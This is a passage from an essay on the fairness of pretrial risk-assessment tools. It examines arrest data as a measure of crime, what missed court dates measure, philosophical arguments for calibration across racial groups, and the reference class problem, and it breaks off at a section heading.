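Uneven policing also affects the arrest and conviction records that go into a score. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that police there arrested Black men for trivial things so often that three past arrests suggested only that a man had been living in the city. For a white man, three arrests were unusual enough to be a warning sign. A tool that ignores race would give both men the same score. That score could accurately predict any new arrest, because the policing that led to three trivial arrests may well lead to a fourth, but it would be misleading about the crimes each man is likely to commit.

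Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding a factor to a model can improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime. They simulated people whose arrests depended on both their behaviour and how heavily police patrolled their neighbourhood. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed area had probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there was more likely to lead to arrest. That person was more likely to be arrested again but less likely to commit another crime. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improved its predictions of arrest but worsened its predictions of crime when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour. Adding an omitted factor, as in the car example, helps only if the recorded outcome is a good measure of the behaviour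 that matters.

### How far arrests misstate offending

The distortion is clearest for drug offences. Mayson notes that Black and white people use marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it far more often. *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (Mitchell and Caudy) found that differences in drug offending could not explain the racial gap in drug arrests. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey that asks people about their own drug use, drug selling and drink-driving. Among men who reported these offences, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested for them.

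The evidence on violent crime points the other way. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, combined police records from 2006 to 2015 with a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether the police knew about it. From the survey, they estimated how likely victims were to report each kind of incident, given details such as injuries, weapons and the offender's relationship to the victim. They then used those estimates to scale up the police records. If half of all incidents of some kind reach the police, for example, each one on file stands for two. For crimes with a single offender, the results were:

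| Offence | Arrests per 100 crimes known to police: white offender | Arrests per 100 crimes known to police: Black offender | Arrests per 100 crimes in all: white offender | Arrests per 100 crimes in all: Black offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 24 | 22 | 5 | 5 |
| Robbery | 33 | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| Aggravated assault | 56 | 40 | 34 | 25 |
| Simple assault | 50 | 38 | 22 | 18 |

Crimes by white offenders were at least as likely to end in arrest as crimes by Black offenders. Much of the gap reflects differences in the crimes themselves, such as whether the victim knew the offender and where the crime took place. After adjusting for these differences, Fogliato and colleagues found that the odds of arrest for robbery were 23% higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, and that the differences for the other three offences were close to zero.

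The adjusted figures help show whether police treat similar crimes alike. The unadjusted figures matter more for interpreting a risk score, because they reflect how many crimes each group commits per arrest, whatever the reason. At the rates for aggravated assault, an arrest rate of 10% in both groups would correspond to offending rates of about 29% for white people and 40% for Black people, if nobody committed more than one assault. These are rough national figures for all offenders, and people awaiting trial may differ. Still, they make heavier policing an unlikely explanation for Kentucky's results, where Black defendants had more arrests for violence than white defendants with the same score.

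The adjusted estimates also depend on the statistical model. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), an earlier analysis of violent crimes, Fogliato and colleagues showed that a poorly fitting model could change the size of the racial gap and even reverse it. They found signs of poor fit in their own model. In assaults on white victims, the offender's race made almost no difference to the chance of arrest, but in assaults on Black victims, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested.

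Comparing victims' descriptions with arrest totals avoids some of this modelling and leads to a similar conclusion. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics brief, makes this comparison for rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault. Victims identified 36% of the offenders as Black and 44% as white. Of the people arrested, 36% were Black and 39% were white. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hispanic people made up 21% of arrests but 12% of the offenders in incidents that victims said had reached the police. Some of that gap may arise because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker is Hispanic.

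Racial gaps in arrests seem to match gaps in offending more closely for property crime than for drug crime, but less closely than for violent crime. The Sentencing Project's report *One in Five* concludes from victim surveys and self-reports that higher arrest rates among people of color correspond to higher rates of offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, for property crimes.

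A scale for arrests of any kind mixes all these offences. To estimate the overall effect on scores, Zilka and colleagues scored 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, on four tools. They first matched Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each offence. On the PSA's new-arrest scale, the Black people scored higher by an average of 1.1% of the scale's range. The researchers then estimated how many crimes had gone unrecorded. For example, if 1 crime in 20 leads to arrest, a group with 100 arrests has committed about 2,000 crimes, and 1,900 are missing from the records. They distributed the missing crimes among the people in each group, partly at random and partly according to past arrests, and matched people again on their estimated total crimes. The gap grew to 7.1% of the range, or about a third of one level. On the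 PSA's violence scale, it grew from 0.9% to 4.7%.

Zilka and colleagues think drug and drink-driving arrests probably explain the larger gap on the new-arrest scale. Their estimate is rough because they applied national arrest rates to one county and assigned crimes to people who may not have committed them. The gap remained when they varied their assumptions, but nobody can check the assigned crimes against what people actually did. They also compared the scores of people with similar past conduct, which does not directly measure whether Black and white people with the same score go on to commit crimes at the same rate.

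### What a missed court date measures

Courts usually know when someone has missed a hearing, so the count of missed court dates does not depend on police noticing them. It is harder to know why the person was absent. Someone who leaves the state to avoid trial counts the same as someone whose bus did not come or who never received notice of the date.

Suppose that at one score level, 4% of each group flee. Another 8% of group A and 20% of group B miss a hearing because they have no transport or did not know the date. In total, 12% of group A and 24% of group B miss court. The score means the same thing in both groups for flight, but not for missed court dates. Two groups could also miss court at the same rate but flee at different rates. The published rates for Pennington County and Kentucky do not separate flight from other reasons for missing court, so they cannot show whether either gap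 reflects a difference in willingness to face trial.

Recorded rates of failure to appear also depend on how judges respond to absences. The PSA counts an absence only if it leads to a warrant or something similar. If judges tend to excuse a first absence in one group and issue warrants in another, the groups' recorded rates will differ even when their attendance is the same. Mayson notes that the definition of failure to appear also varies by jurisdiction.

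MDRC suggests that researchers could count chronic failures to appear instead of single ones, to separate wilful absence from problems such as transport. This would exclude one-off mishaps, but a person without a car may miss several hearings for that reason. A record of why each person was absent, or of who left the area and stayed away, would be much better evidence of flight.

### Does prediction only mirror the past?

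Mayson argues that the important choice is which event to predict, and that critics of these tools often blame the wrong thing. All prediction, whether by a checklist or a judge's intuition, relies on past patterns continuing. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, any accurate forecast of arrest will be higher for Black people on average. Removing race from the inputs does not change this, and neither does returning the decision to judges, who also rely on the past, but less transparently.

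This argument explains why one group may have more high scores than another, but not why the same score has different outcome rates. If a tool predicted arrest perfectly well from unequal records, the groups would still have equal arrest rates at each score. The gaps in Kentucky and Pennington County must therefore have other causes.

Mayson distinguishes two reasons why past arrests may differ by race. Police may arrest one group more often for the same conduct, or the groups may commit a particular crime at different rates. She attributes differences in crime rates to segregation and poverty, not to any innate tendency. If unequal enforcement has distorted the arrest data and nobody can correct the distortion, she thinks courts should not use the data to justify any restraint. If the data reflect real differences in serious crime, she would keep the prediction and change how courts respond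 to it. She takes no position on which explanation fits arrests for violent crime. The victim surveys suggest that unequal enforcement explains little of the national difference between Black and white people's arrest rates for serious violence.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the idea that algorithms merely mirror the past. They report that common statistical models worsened the racial bias in data on people scored with COMPAS. They also argue that a tool's accuracy at predicting rearrest is a poor guide to its value if rearrest is itself a biased measure, and the arithmetic of arrest and offending supports this argument. They are less convincing when they write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. Beck's figures provide such evidence for nonfatal violence,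 and they come from victims' descriptions, which do not depend on whom the police arrested. Victims identified 29% of violent offenders as Black, while Black people made up 13% of the population.

A defender of risk scores could reply that a tool should be judged only on the outcome it is said to predict. If a tool predicts arrest and courts call it a prediction of arrest, unequal policing does not make the prediction false. Courts can also check arrest rates, while nobody has a full count of crimes. Mayson accepts part of this argument and warns that without known offending rates, an adjusted score would match "neither the data nor any demonstrable reality". The PSA's label for the outcome has improved. Mayson cites a 2016 document in which the PSA's makers called it "new criminal activity", whereas the current materials call it "new criminal arrest".

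But a judge may restrict someone's freedom to prevent crime or flight, so an arrest matters to that decision mainly as evidence of a crime, and accurately labeling the outcome "arrest" doesn't make it good evidence. The surveys give judges some reason to treat an arrest for serious violence as comparable evidence for Black and white defendants. Judges have much less reason to do so when a scale counts every arrest, because a new arrest for marijuana possession then raises the outcome rate as much as one for robbery.

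## The case for requiring the same meaning across races

A court that has chosen an outcome to predict and can count it reliably must still decide whether a tool is acceptable if people at level 4 have that outcome more often in one racial group than in another. Four arguments support the view that such a tool is unacceptable. They start from different premises, and some support a weaker requirement than their defenders suggest.

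### A score as evidence

One argument treats a score as a piece of evidence about a person:

1. Judges use a score as evidence of how likely someone is to miss court or be arrested.
2. If outcome rates at a score differ by race, the score supports one belief about a Black defendant and another about a white defendant.
3. It is unfair for the same score to support different beliefs about two people because of their race.
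4. So a fair score has the same outcome rate in every racial group.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration within groups in this way. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he adds that fairness may require only that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. Whether that rate matches the stated probability would then be a matter of accuracy.

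The third premise is the hardest to defend. Hedden writes only that unequal rates seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. The PSA assigns everyone to a level by the same rule, even where outcome rates within that level differ by race, as they do at Kentucky's lowest failure-to-appear level. The difference matters only once someone reads the score and forms a belief from it. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that people do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration.

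### One standard for everyone

The equal-treatment argument is about what judges do with the score:

1. Courts should restrict people's freedom at the same probability of harm, whatever their race.
2. A judge who relies on the score alone treats everyone at the same level alike.
3. If outcome rates at that level differ by race, the judge restricts members of one group at a lower probability of harm than members of the other.
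4. So a judge who relies on such a score holds the groups to different standards.

The first premise is older than risk scores. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) quotes the psychologist Robert Guion, who in 1966 defined unfair discrimination in employment as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of being hired. Hedden similarly writes in a 2020 blog post that it would be unfair, for example, to predict that Black people will reoffend if they score above 0.7, but white people only if they score above 0.8.

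A score whose outcome rates differ by race can have the same effect even when the cutoff is identical. Suppose Pennington County ordered regular check-ins for everyone at level 2 or above for failure to appear. It would impose them on white defendants at level 2, 18% of whom missed court, but not on Native American defendants at level 1, 57% of whom missed court.

Corbett-Davies and Goel show the same problem between women and men in Broward County, Florida. Among people with a COMPAS score of 7, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. If judges detained everyone with a score of 7 or more, they would jail some women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men they released.

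Corbett-Davies and Goel think designers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, and judges should then apply one threshold to everyone. Such estimates will usually have the same meaning across groups, but Corbett-Davies and Goel regard this as largely incidental and do not conclude that equal outcome rates are what make a tool fair. A judge could also apply one standard by correcting a score whose meaning differs by group, for example by reading a woman's 7 as a 5.

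### What judges would do with an uneven score

If the groups are racial ones, that correction requires the judge to take race into account. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, consider this a highly undesirable side effect of a tool that is not calibrated for each group. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Judges want to estimate risk accurately.
2. If outcome rates at a score differ by race, a judge who considers both score and race can make a better estimate than one who considers only the score.
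3. So an uneven score gives judges an incentive to take race into account.
4. Judges should not have that incentive.
5. So a tool should have the same outcome rates in every racial group.

This argument rests only on the widely shared view that judges should not treat people differently because of race, so it does not require a theory of what makes a score unfair in itself. Under U.S. constitutional law, courts also treat the government's explicit use of race as suspect and review it closely.

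Some evidence suggests that judges respond to such incentives. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention anecdotal reports of judges who mentally lower women's risk scores. But judges can respond only to a gap they know about or suspect, and many courts have never compared outcome rates by race. Even if a score is calibrated, judges' own biases could lead them to read it differently for different groups, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge.

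The incentive argument is stronger when combined with the equal-treatment argument. If the same score corresponds to different risks for different racial groups, a judge must either ignore race and hold the groups to different standards of risk, or take race into account to apply one standard. With a score that means the same thing for every group, the judge can ignore race and still apply one standard.

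Elzayn and Goldin (2026) argue in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that miscalibration should be treated as a matter of degree, because the reasons for objecting to it grow stronger as the gap between groups widens. In Kentucky, the gaps in missed court dates at most levels are too small to give judges much reason to consider race, but the 41-point gap at level 1 in Pennington County gives judges there a strong reason to do so.

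Elzayn and Goldin measure the gap at each score, then average the gaps, giving more weight to scores shared by many people from both groups. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a tool that overstated one group's risk at low scores and understated it at high scores could have an average gap of zero. Courts would still need to look at the gap at each score.

### The definition of bias in psychological testing

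The fourth argument applies an established definition of test bias to risk scores:

1. A test is biased for a group if its predictions for members of that group are consistently too high or too low.
2. If outcome rates at the same score consistently differ by race, a single prediction for everyone at that score will be consistently wrong for at least one group.
3. So a risk score with consistent racial gaps is biased.

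The definition comes from T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, many people asked whether standardised tests discriminated against Black applicants. Cleary tested whether the SAT predicted college grades equally well for Black and white students at three integrated colleges, and reported the results in *Test Bias* (1966), a research report that led to a 1968 article in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Cleary identified Black students from class photographs, an admissions office's records and a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

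Cleary fitted a line relating test scores to grades for each group. A common line works for everyone only if the groups' lines coincide; otherwise its predictions are too high or too low for some group. Cleary found no significant difference between the lines at the two eastern colleges. At the third college, in the southwest, the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by Cleary's definition the test was slightly biased in their favour. Researchers now use the same model to look for differences in slope and intercept in pretrial scores.

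Cleary distinguished bias from unfairness, writing in the 1966 definition only that a biased test may carry a "connotation of 'unfair'", particularly if its predictions are too low. With a pretrial score, the harm comes from predictions that are too high.

The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected that Cleary's approach assumes the outcome is a relevant, reliable and unbiased measure. Later, larger studies also found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they received, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this could happen if college grades were more biased than the test. Using arrests to measure crime raises the same problem.

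Thorndike proposed a different standard, under which the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. In the invented court with groups A and B, the score meets Cleary's standard because it has the same meaning for both groups at all six levels, but it fails Thorndike's. With the cutoff at level 4, the court labels 260 people in group A as high risk, while 200 people in the group had a new arrest, a ratio of 1.3. In group B, it labels 600, while 300 had a new arrest, a ratio of 2.

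In 1971, Richard Darlington proved that the two standards are compatible only if the test is perfect or the groups do not differ in the outcome. He expressed both in terms of correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Cleary's standard requires that

correlation of group and score = correlation of group and outcome ÷ correlation of score and outcome

Thorndike's standard requires the correlation between group and score to equal the correlation between group and outcome. If the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2, the correlation between group and score must also be 0.2. Cleary's standard would instead require 0.4 if the score's correlation with the outcome is 0.5, and 0.8 if it is 0.25. The weaker the test, the further apart the groups' scores must be to meet Cleary's standard.

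According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of them, later wrote that the field had never agreed on how to decide whether a test was fair. Cleary's model gives researchers a clear way to find a gap, but they need one of the other arguments to show that the gap is unfair.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden also defends calibration indirectly, by trying to rule out the alternatives. Researchers have proposed many statistical conditions for a fair predictor and proved that several of them cannot all hold when groups have different base rates. Hedden looks for an obviously fair predictor and checks which conditions it breaks, since any condition that a perfectly fair predictor can break is not necessary for fairness.

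In his example, each person receives a weighted coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the person's score, predicting heads if it is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do better.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the first 12 coins and 1 of the other 8 land heads. In room B, the figures are 6 of 10 and 4 of 10. Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the rooms differ on all ten rival measures:

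| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that were right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that were right | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
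| Share of all predictions that were wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| People predicted to get heads ÷ people who did | 1.2 | 1 |

The rooms differ because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B are close to even. Nobody has been unfair to the people in room B. The scores are calibrated within each group, since 75% of people with a score of 0.75 got heads, and every other score also matches the share of people who got heads.

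Predictive parity is one of the conditions that fail, because a prediction of heads is right more often in room A than in room B. If Hedden is right, people given a label such as "high risk" can have different outcome rates in two groups without the prediction being unfair, as long as the scores behind the label are accurate.

The example does much less to show that calibration is necessary, and Hedden acknowledges that it provides no positive argument for calibration. The predictor assigns each person their true chance, so it would be calibrated in any room. The example also doesn't compare outcome rates at the same score, because no score occurs in both rooms. The positive case for calibration still depends on the evidential argument and its disputed third premise.

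Calibration may require a predictor to use group membership, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B have a 30% chance. If the rooms are the same size, a predictor that ignores the room can do no better than give everyone a score of 0.2, which is too high for room A and too low for room B. It can be calibrated for both rooms only if it takes the room into account. Hedden would be inclined to use the room and give up the idea that a fair predictor must ignore group membership. Many people would make the opposite choice if the groups were races instead of rooms.

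### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's proof but argue that it does not apply to most predictions about people. Anyone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot release the same defendant that often, so it has to rely on what other defendants did. The PSA uses a person's own record, but the points for each item come from other people's cases.

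Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally. They imagine two ways to price car insurance. One uses only the driver's own history, while the other also uses the accidents of similar drivers, such as people of the same age. The second makes a careful driver pay for other people's accidents, which conflicts with the principle of treating people as individuals. A strong enough reason, such as preventing serious harm, can override that principle. But the prediction might then be fair only if its mistakes harmed different groups proportionately, and ensuring this might require one of the conditions that Hedden rejects.

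This means one of the rival conditions could still be necessary, but it doesn't show that any of them is, and Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which one would be. Hedden's paper also contains a version of the example that is harder for them to dismiss, in which an accurate predictor of reoffending scores people who are then sent to two rooms at random. The rooms may again differ on every rival measure, though the predictor is not unfair to anyone because of their room. In practice, such a predictor would have to learn from other people's data, so relying on group data does not by itself make the rival conditions necessary.

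The bigger difference between the example and a courtroom is that race is not like a randomly assigned room. Hedden agrees that race is a basis of historical oppression and affects both people's records and their behaviour, but he replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary for fairness in general. He is right, but someone could still hold that the condition is necessary for groups with such a history. The coin example cannot settle that question, or which group's outcome rate should apply to a person who belongs to many groups.

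### Why the same meaning is not enough

A score can mean the same thing for every racial group and still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default on loans at similar rates, but more Black applicants live in neighbourhoods where defaults are common. The bank scores people by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history.

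Suppose that applicants with a good credit record default 5% of the time and those with a poor record 30% of the time, whatever their race. In the north of the city, 80% of applicants have a good record, so the overall default rate is 10%. In the south, 40% do, and the rate is 20%. These proportions are the same for both races, but 80 of every 100 Black applicants live in the south, compared with 20 of every 100 white applicants. The bank lends only to people with a score below 15%:

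| Per 100 applicants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Have a good credit record | 48 | 72 |
| Have a good record but live in the south, so the bank refuses them | 32 | 8 |
| Have a poor record but live in the north, so the bank lends to them | 4 | 16 |

The score is perfectly calibrated for both races, but the bank refuses two-thirds of the Black applicants with good records and one-ninth of the white ones. It also loses money, because it lends to people with a 30% chance of default while refusing others with a 5% chance. The example resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that an inexperienced designer could produce the same result by leaving out important information.

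The same trick could work in a court. If the average risk among white defendants were below the level at which judges detain people, a designer could give every white defendant that average as a score. The scores would be calibrated, and no white defendant would be detained, however dangerous. Requiring only that a score mean the same thing for every group, without full calibration, is weaker still. A tool that gave the safest people the highest scores would meet that requirement as long as it did so for every group.

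Another problem is that a court can bring a label closer to predictive parity by adopting a double standard. In the invented court, 36% of people labelled high risk in group A had a new arrest, compared with 39% in group B. If the court started the label at level 3 in group B but kept it at level 4 in group A, the rate in group B would fall to 35%, narrowing the gap. But the court would then label another 180 people in group B as high risk even though their arrest rate was 20%, the same as that of 200 people in group A who would remain unlabelled.

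### When does an uneven score wrong someone?

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the score. They equate unfairness with one kind of discrimination, which is treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, when that treatment leaves the group worse off than others or comes from hostility or a belief that the group is inferior. If nobody acts from such motives, a score that means different things for different groups is unfair only if its use leaves one group worse off.

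In their first case, Ann and Bob use a service that gives each film a score, which they take to be the probability that they will enjoy it. A film they enjoy is worth 1 to them, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. With a probability *p* of enjoyment, the expected value of watching is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive when *p* is above 0.5, so they should watch films with a score above 0.5. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. If all true probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation, the maximum possible. Suppose Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, capped at 1. He then watches every film with a true probability above 0.3, including those between 0.3 and 0.5 that he should skip, and his average gain falls to 0.21. The service leaves men worse off than women, so Loi and Heitz count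 it as discrimination.

Equal error rates would not solve this problem. Suppose men and women watch equally many films that they should have skipped, but the men had a 10% chance of liking each one and the women had a 40% chance. The expected loss is 0.8 per film for men and 0.2 for women. But an inaccurate score does no harm if it never moves a film across the 0.5 line. Loi and Heitz consider this unlikely in practice, partly because people have different alternatives to watching a film and so draw the line in different places. Judges also differ in how much risk they will accept, so a gap that doesn't affect decisions in one courtroom could change them in another.

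Their second case is a judge who decides whether to release prisoners on parole. The only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge starts with a calibrated score but sets different cutoffs for men and women so that the error rates are equal. If men and women reoffend at different rates overall, those labeled "high risk" cannot then reoffend at the same rate in both groups. But among people who would not reoffend, men and women are equally likely to stay in prison, so neither group is worse off on this measure. Loi and Heitz conclude that the difference in what the label means is not discriminatory.

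This second case is weaker evidence against the same-meaning requirement than it first appears. The two-value label has different outcome rates across the groups, but the score behind it is still calibrated. Loi and Heitz reply that the label determines whether someone goes free. That is a good reason not to insist on predictive parity, but it doesn't show that it is acceptable for a tool to have different outcome rates at every score level. The judge also treats a man and a woman with the same probability of reoffending differently, which the equal-treatment argument rules out. Loi and Heitz compare average harm to groups, whereas that argument compares individuals who pose the same risk.

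Loi and Heitz acknowledge that the result also depends on which harms count. They leave out the victims of people whom the judge releases, and they average the harm only over people who would not reoffend. If 800 of every 1,000 men and 900 of every 1,000 women would not reoffend, and 20% of these people stay in prison in each group, the judge wrongly holds 160 men and 180 women, so women are worse off when the harm is averaged over everyone. Loi and Heitz note that the judge would then need a different balance of error rates, which still would not require the label to mean the same thing for both groups.

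Pretrial scores resemble the parole case more than the film case, because the judge reads the score and someone else bears most of the consequences. Whether a gap leaves a group worse off therefore depends on what the court does at each level. If Pennington County used its failure-to-appear scale to decide who must wear an electronic monitor, Native American defendants at level 1 would avoid monitoring, while white defendants who miss court much less often would have to wear monitors. If it used the scale to decide who gets court date reminders, the same Native American defendants would not get reminders that could keep them from missing a hearing and facing a warrant.

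## Which group's outcome rate gives one person's score its meaning

A defendant at Pennington County's lowest failure-to-appear level might be a 45-year-old Native American woman with a job and a car. Native American defendants at that level missed court 57% of the time, but the rate may be much lower among women her age, or among people with cars. People who argue for equal outcome rates by race treat each defendant as a member of a racial group, but every defendant also belongs to many other groups whose outcome rates at the same score may differ.

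This is the **reference class problem**. An estimate of one person's probability depends on the group used to make it, and everyone belongs to more than one group. The logician John Venn wrote about the problem in the 19th century, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that the problem defeats the usual reason for wanting equal outcome rates by race.

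### Emily's score of 8

Hu imagines a tool that gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% chance of the outcome, to people in eight groups of equal size. Their actual outcome rates are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The rate is 80% for both Black and white people and at each age, so the tool is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

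Emily is a white woman of 20. Her score corresponds to an 80% chance of the outcome if the judge thinks of her as white, 67.5% if the judge thinks of her as a woman, and 70% if the judge considers her race, sex and age together. The table also gives a figure of 65% for white women of both ages, which Hu does not mention. So a judge who learned Emily's race, then her sex, then her age would go from 80% to 65% to 70%. If the judge restricts only people with at least a 75% chance of the outcome, whether Emily is restricted depends on which group the judge has in mind.

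Hu's argument runs as follows:

1. Equal outcome rates by race are supposed to let a judge read a score in the same way for any two people, whatever their race.
2. Each of those people belongs to many groups.
3. Unless a tool predicts perfectly, its scores will be calibrated in some of those groups and miscalibrated in others.
4. So equal rates by race settle what a person's score means only if race is the right reference class for that person.
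5. Race is the right class for everyone only if no further fact about anyone, such as their age, sex or disability, would change the estimate.
6. That is very unlikely, so equal rates by race do not settle what one person's score means.

The objection is to the step from groups to individuals in arguments like Hedden's, which treat a score as evidence about a person. It applies equally to the weaker condition that compares groups only with each other.

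Hu supports the third step by pointing out that anyone can define a group containing only people a tool is wrong about. If 100 people have a score of 30% and 30 of them are arrested, those 30 are a group with an arrest rate of 100%. Nobody could have picked them out beforehand, so it would be odd to blame the tool for giving them a score of 30%. The argument also applies to groups that courts can identify beforehand, since courts know every defendant's sex and age. Women with a given COMPAS score, for example, reoffend less often than men with the same score.

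Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. For Emily, that would give 70%. But as a real court narrows the group, it soon has too few cases for a reliable rate. The Bernalillo County study had 1,690 cases with Black defendants. Dividing them by six score levels, sex and two age bands leaves an average of 70 cases per group, and dividing again by two yes-or-no facts leaves about 18. With 18 cases, chance alone can easily move an outcome rate by 10 percentage points. A court may also have good figures for white women and for people with disabilities, but too few cases of white women with disabilities. Neither of the larger groups is narrower than the other, so Reichenbach's suggestion gives no way to choose between them.

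Hu adds that a reliable method for finding the right class would make equal rates by race redundant, because the judge could look up the rate for that class. This argument is less convincing for courts, where one person designs the tool and another reads the score. A judge who sees only the score would still want to know whether it can be read the same way for everyone.

Unequal outcome rates by race are more informative than equal ones. Hu accepts that a score miscalibrated within groups means different things for at least two people. So if a racial gap is too large to be chance, like the one at Pennington County's lowest level, that score level must mix people with different risks, though the gap doesn't show any one person's risk. When the rates are equal, the level may still mix people with different risks, as it does in Hu's table.

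### Averages, and unfairness because of race

One reply is that equal outcome rates are only a claim about averages. If a court picks a Black person and a white person at random from those with a score of 8, each has the same chance of the outcome. Hu answers that a tool scores individuals, and that there is no "woman score" beyond the scores of particular women. Emily can take little comfort from learning that white people with her score are, on average, like Black people with her score. If equal rates describe only averages, they also lose their original appeal, which was that a judge could use them to interpret the score of the person in court.

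Hu is right about the person in court, but averages matter more when a court writes a rule. A court that orders check-ins for everyone at level 3 or above decides about thousands of people at once, and the average rates determine how many people in each group must check in even though they would have come to court anyway.

Hedden replies differently. He is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group, which he distinguishes from unfairness to the group itself and from other kinds, such as marking down a job applicant for poor eye contact. Relying on a score whose meaning differs by race seems to him unfair in the first way.

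Hu objects that this again assumes race is the right reference class. Hu also argues that a judge who acts on a score alone does not treat the defendant as a Black person any more than as a woman or a 35-year-old. Even if the score is wrong for her, outcome rates do not show which of the groups she belongs to explains the error. In the earlier car ownership example, 14% of group A and 22% of group B missed court at level 3, only because fewer people in group B had cars. A judge who read level 3 as an 18% risk for everyone would overestimate the risk of car owners in both groups, whose true risk was 10%. Car owners in group B suffer the same error as those in group A, and for the same reason, despite the racial gap in the rates.

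Sometimes a tool does treat people worse because of their group. It may use race as an input, or it may predict poorly for a small minority because its designers had few cases to learn from. Hu accepts this, but outcome rates alone are not enough to establish it, so someone has to examine how the tool works.

### Priority for race

A defender of equal rates could also say that race deserves priority even if it is not the most informative group. Similarly, Hu reports that the philosopher Benjamin Eva would protect groups that matter because of their "important social, political, economic and historical origins and ramifications", without requiring a tool to fit every possible group. Race is an obvious example of such a group in American courts.

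History can explain why racial gaps deserve special attention, but it doesn't make race the best guide to an individual's risk. Treating it that way is a familiar form of stereotyping. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the Black historian John Hope Franklin and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, and few of its members were. But the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin, a member, did not, so clothing defined a much better reference class than race did.

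Hu's own objection to giving some groups priority is that it permits systematic errors for groups defined by any other trait. In the table with Emily, Black people with a score of 8 have an outcome rate of 80%, which matches the score, but 20-year-old Black women with the same score have a rate of 60%. A court that checked outcome rates only by race would approve the tool, and judges would overestimate these women's risk by 20 percentage points. Hu connects this with a central idea of intersectionality theory, that analyzing a group's average member tends to overlook its worst-off members.

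The demand that a score mean the same thing for every racial group can still be defended as a requirement on tools and court rules that outcome rates at each score level not differ substantially between groups. Meeting this requirement does not justify a judge in concluding that a particular Black defendant and a particular white defendant at level 4 are equally risky. Hu leaves room for such a requirement, noting that the argument need not trouble people who value fairness to groups or who use calibration to look for other kinds of unfairness.

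Two of the earlier arguments still support this narrower demand. The argument about incentives rests only on the premise that race adds information to an uneven score. Other facts may add more, but judges would still have a reason to consider race. The equal-treatment argument still holds as a claim that rules should not restrict one racial group at a lower average risk than another. Both arguments also apply to sex and age, so limiting the demand to race requires the historical reasons too.

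### Eva's drivers

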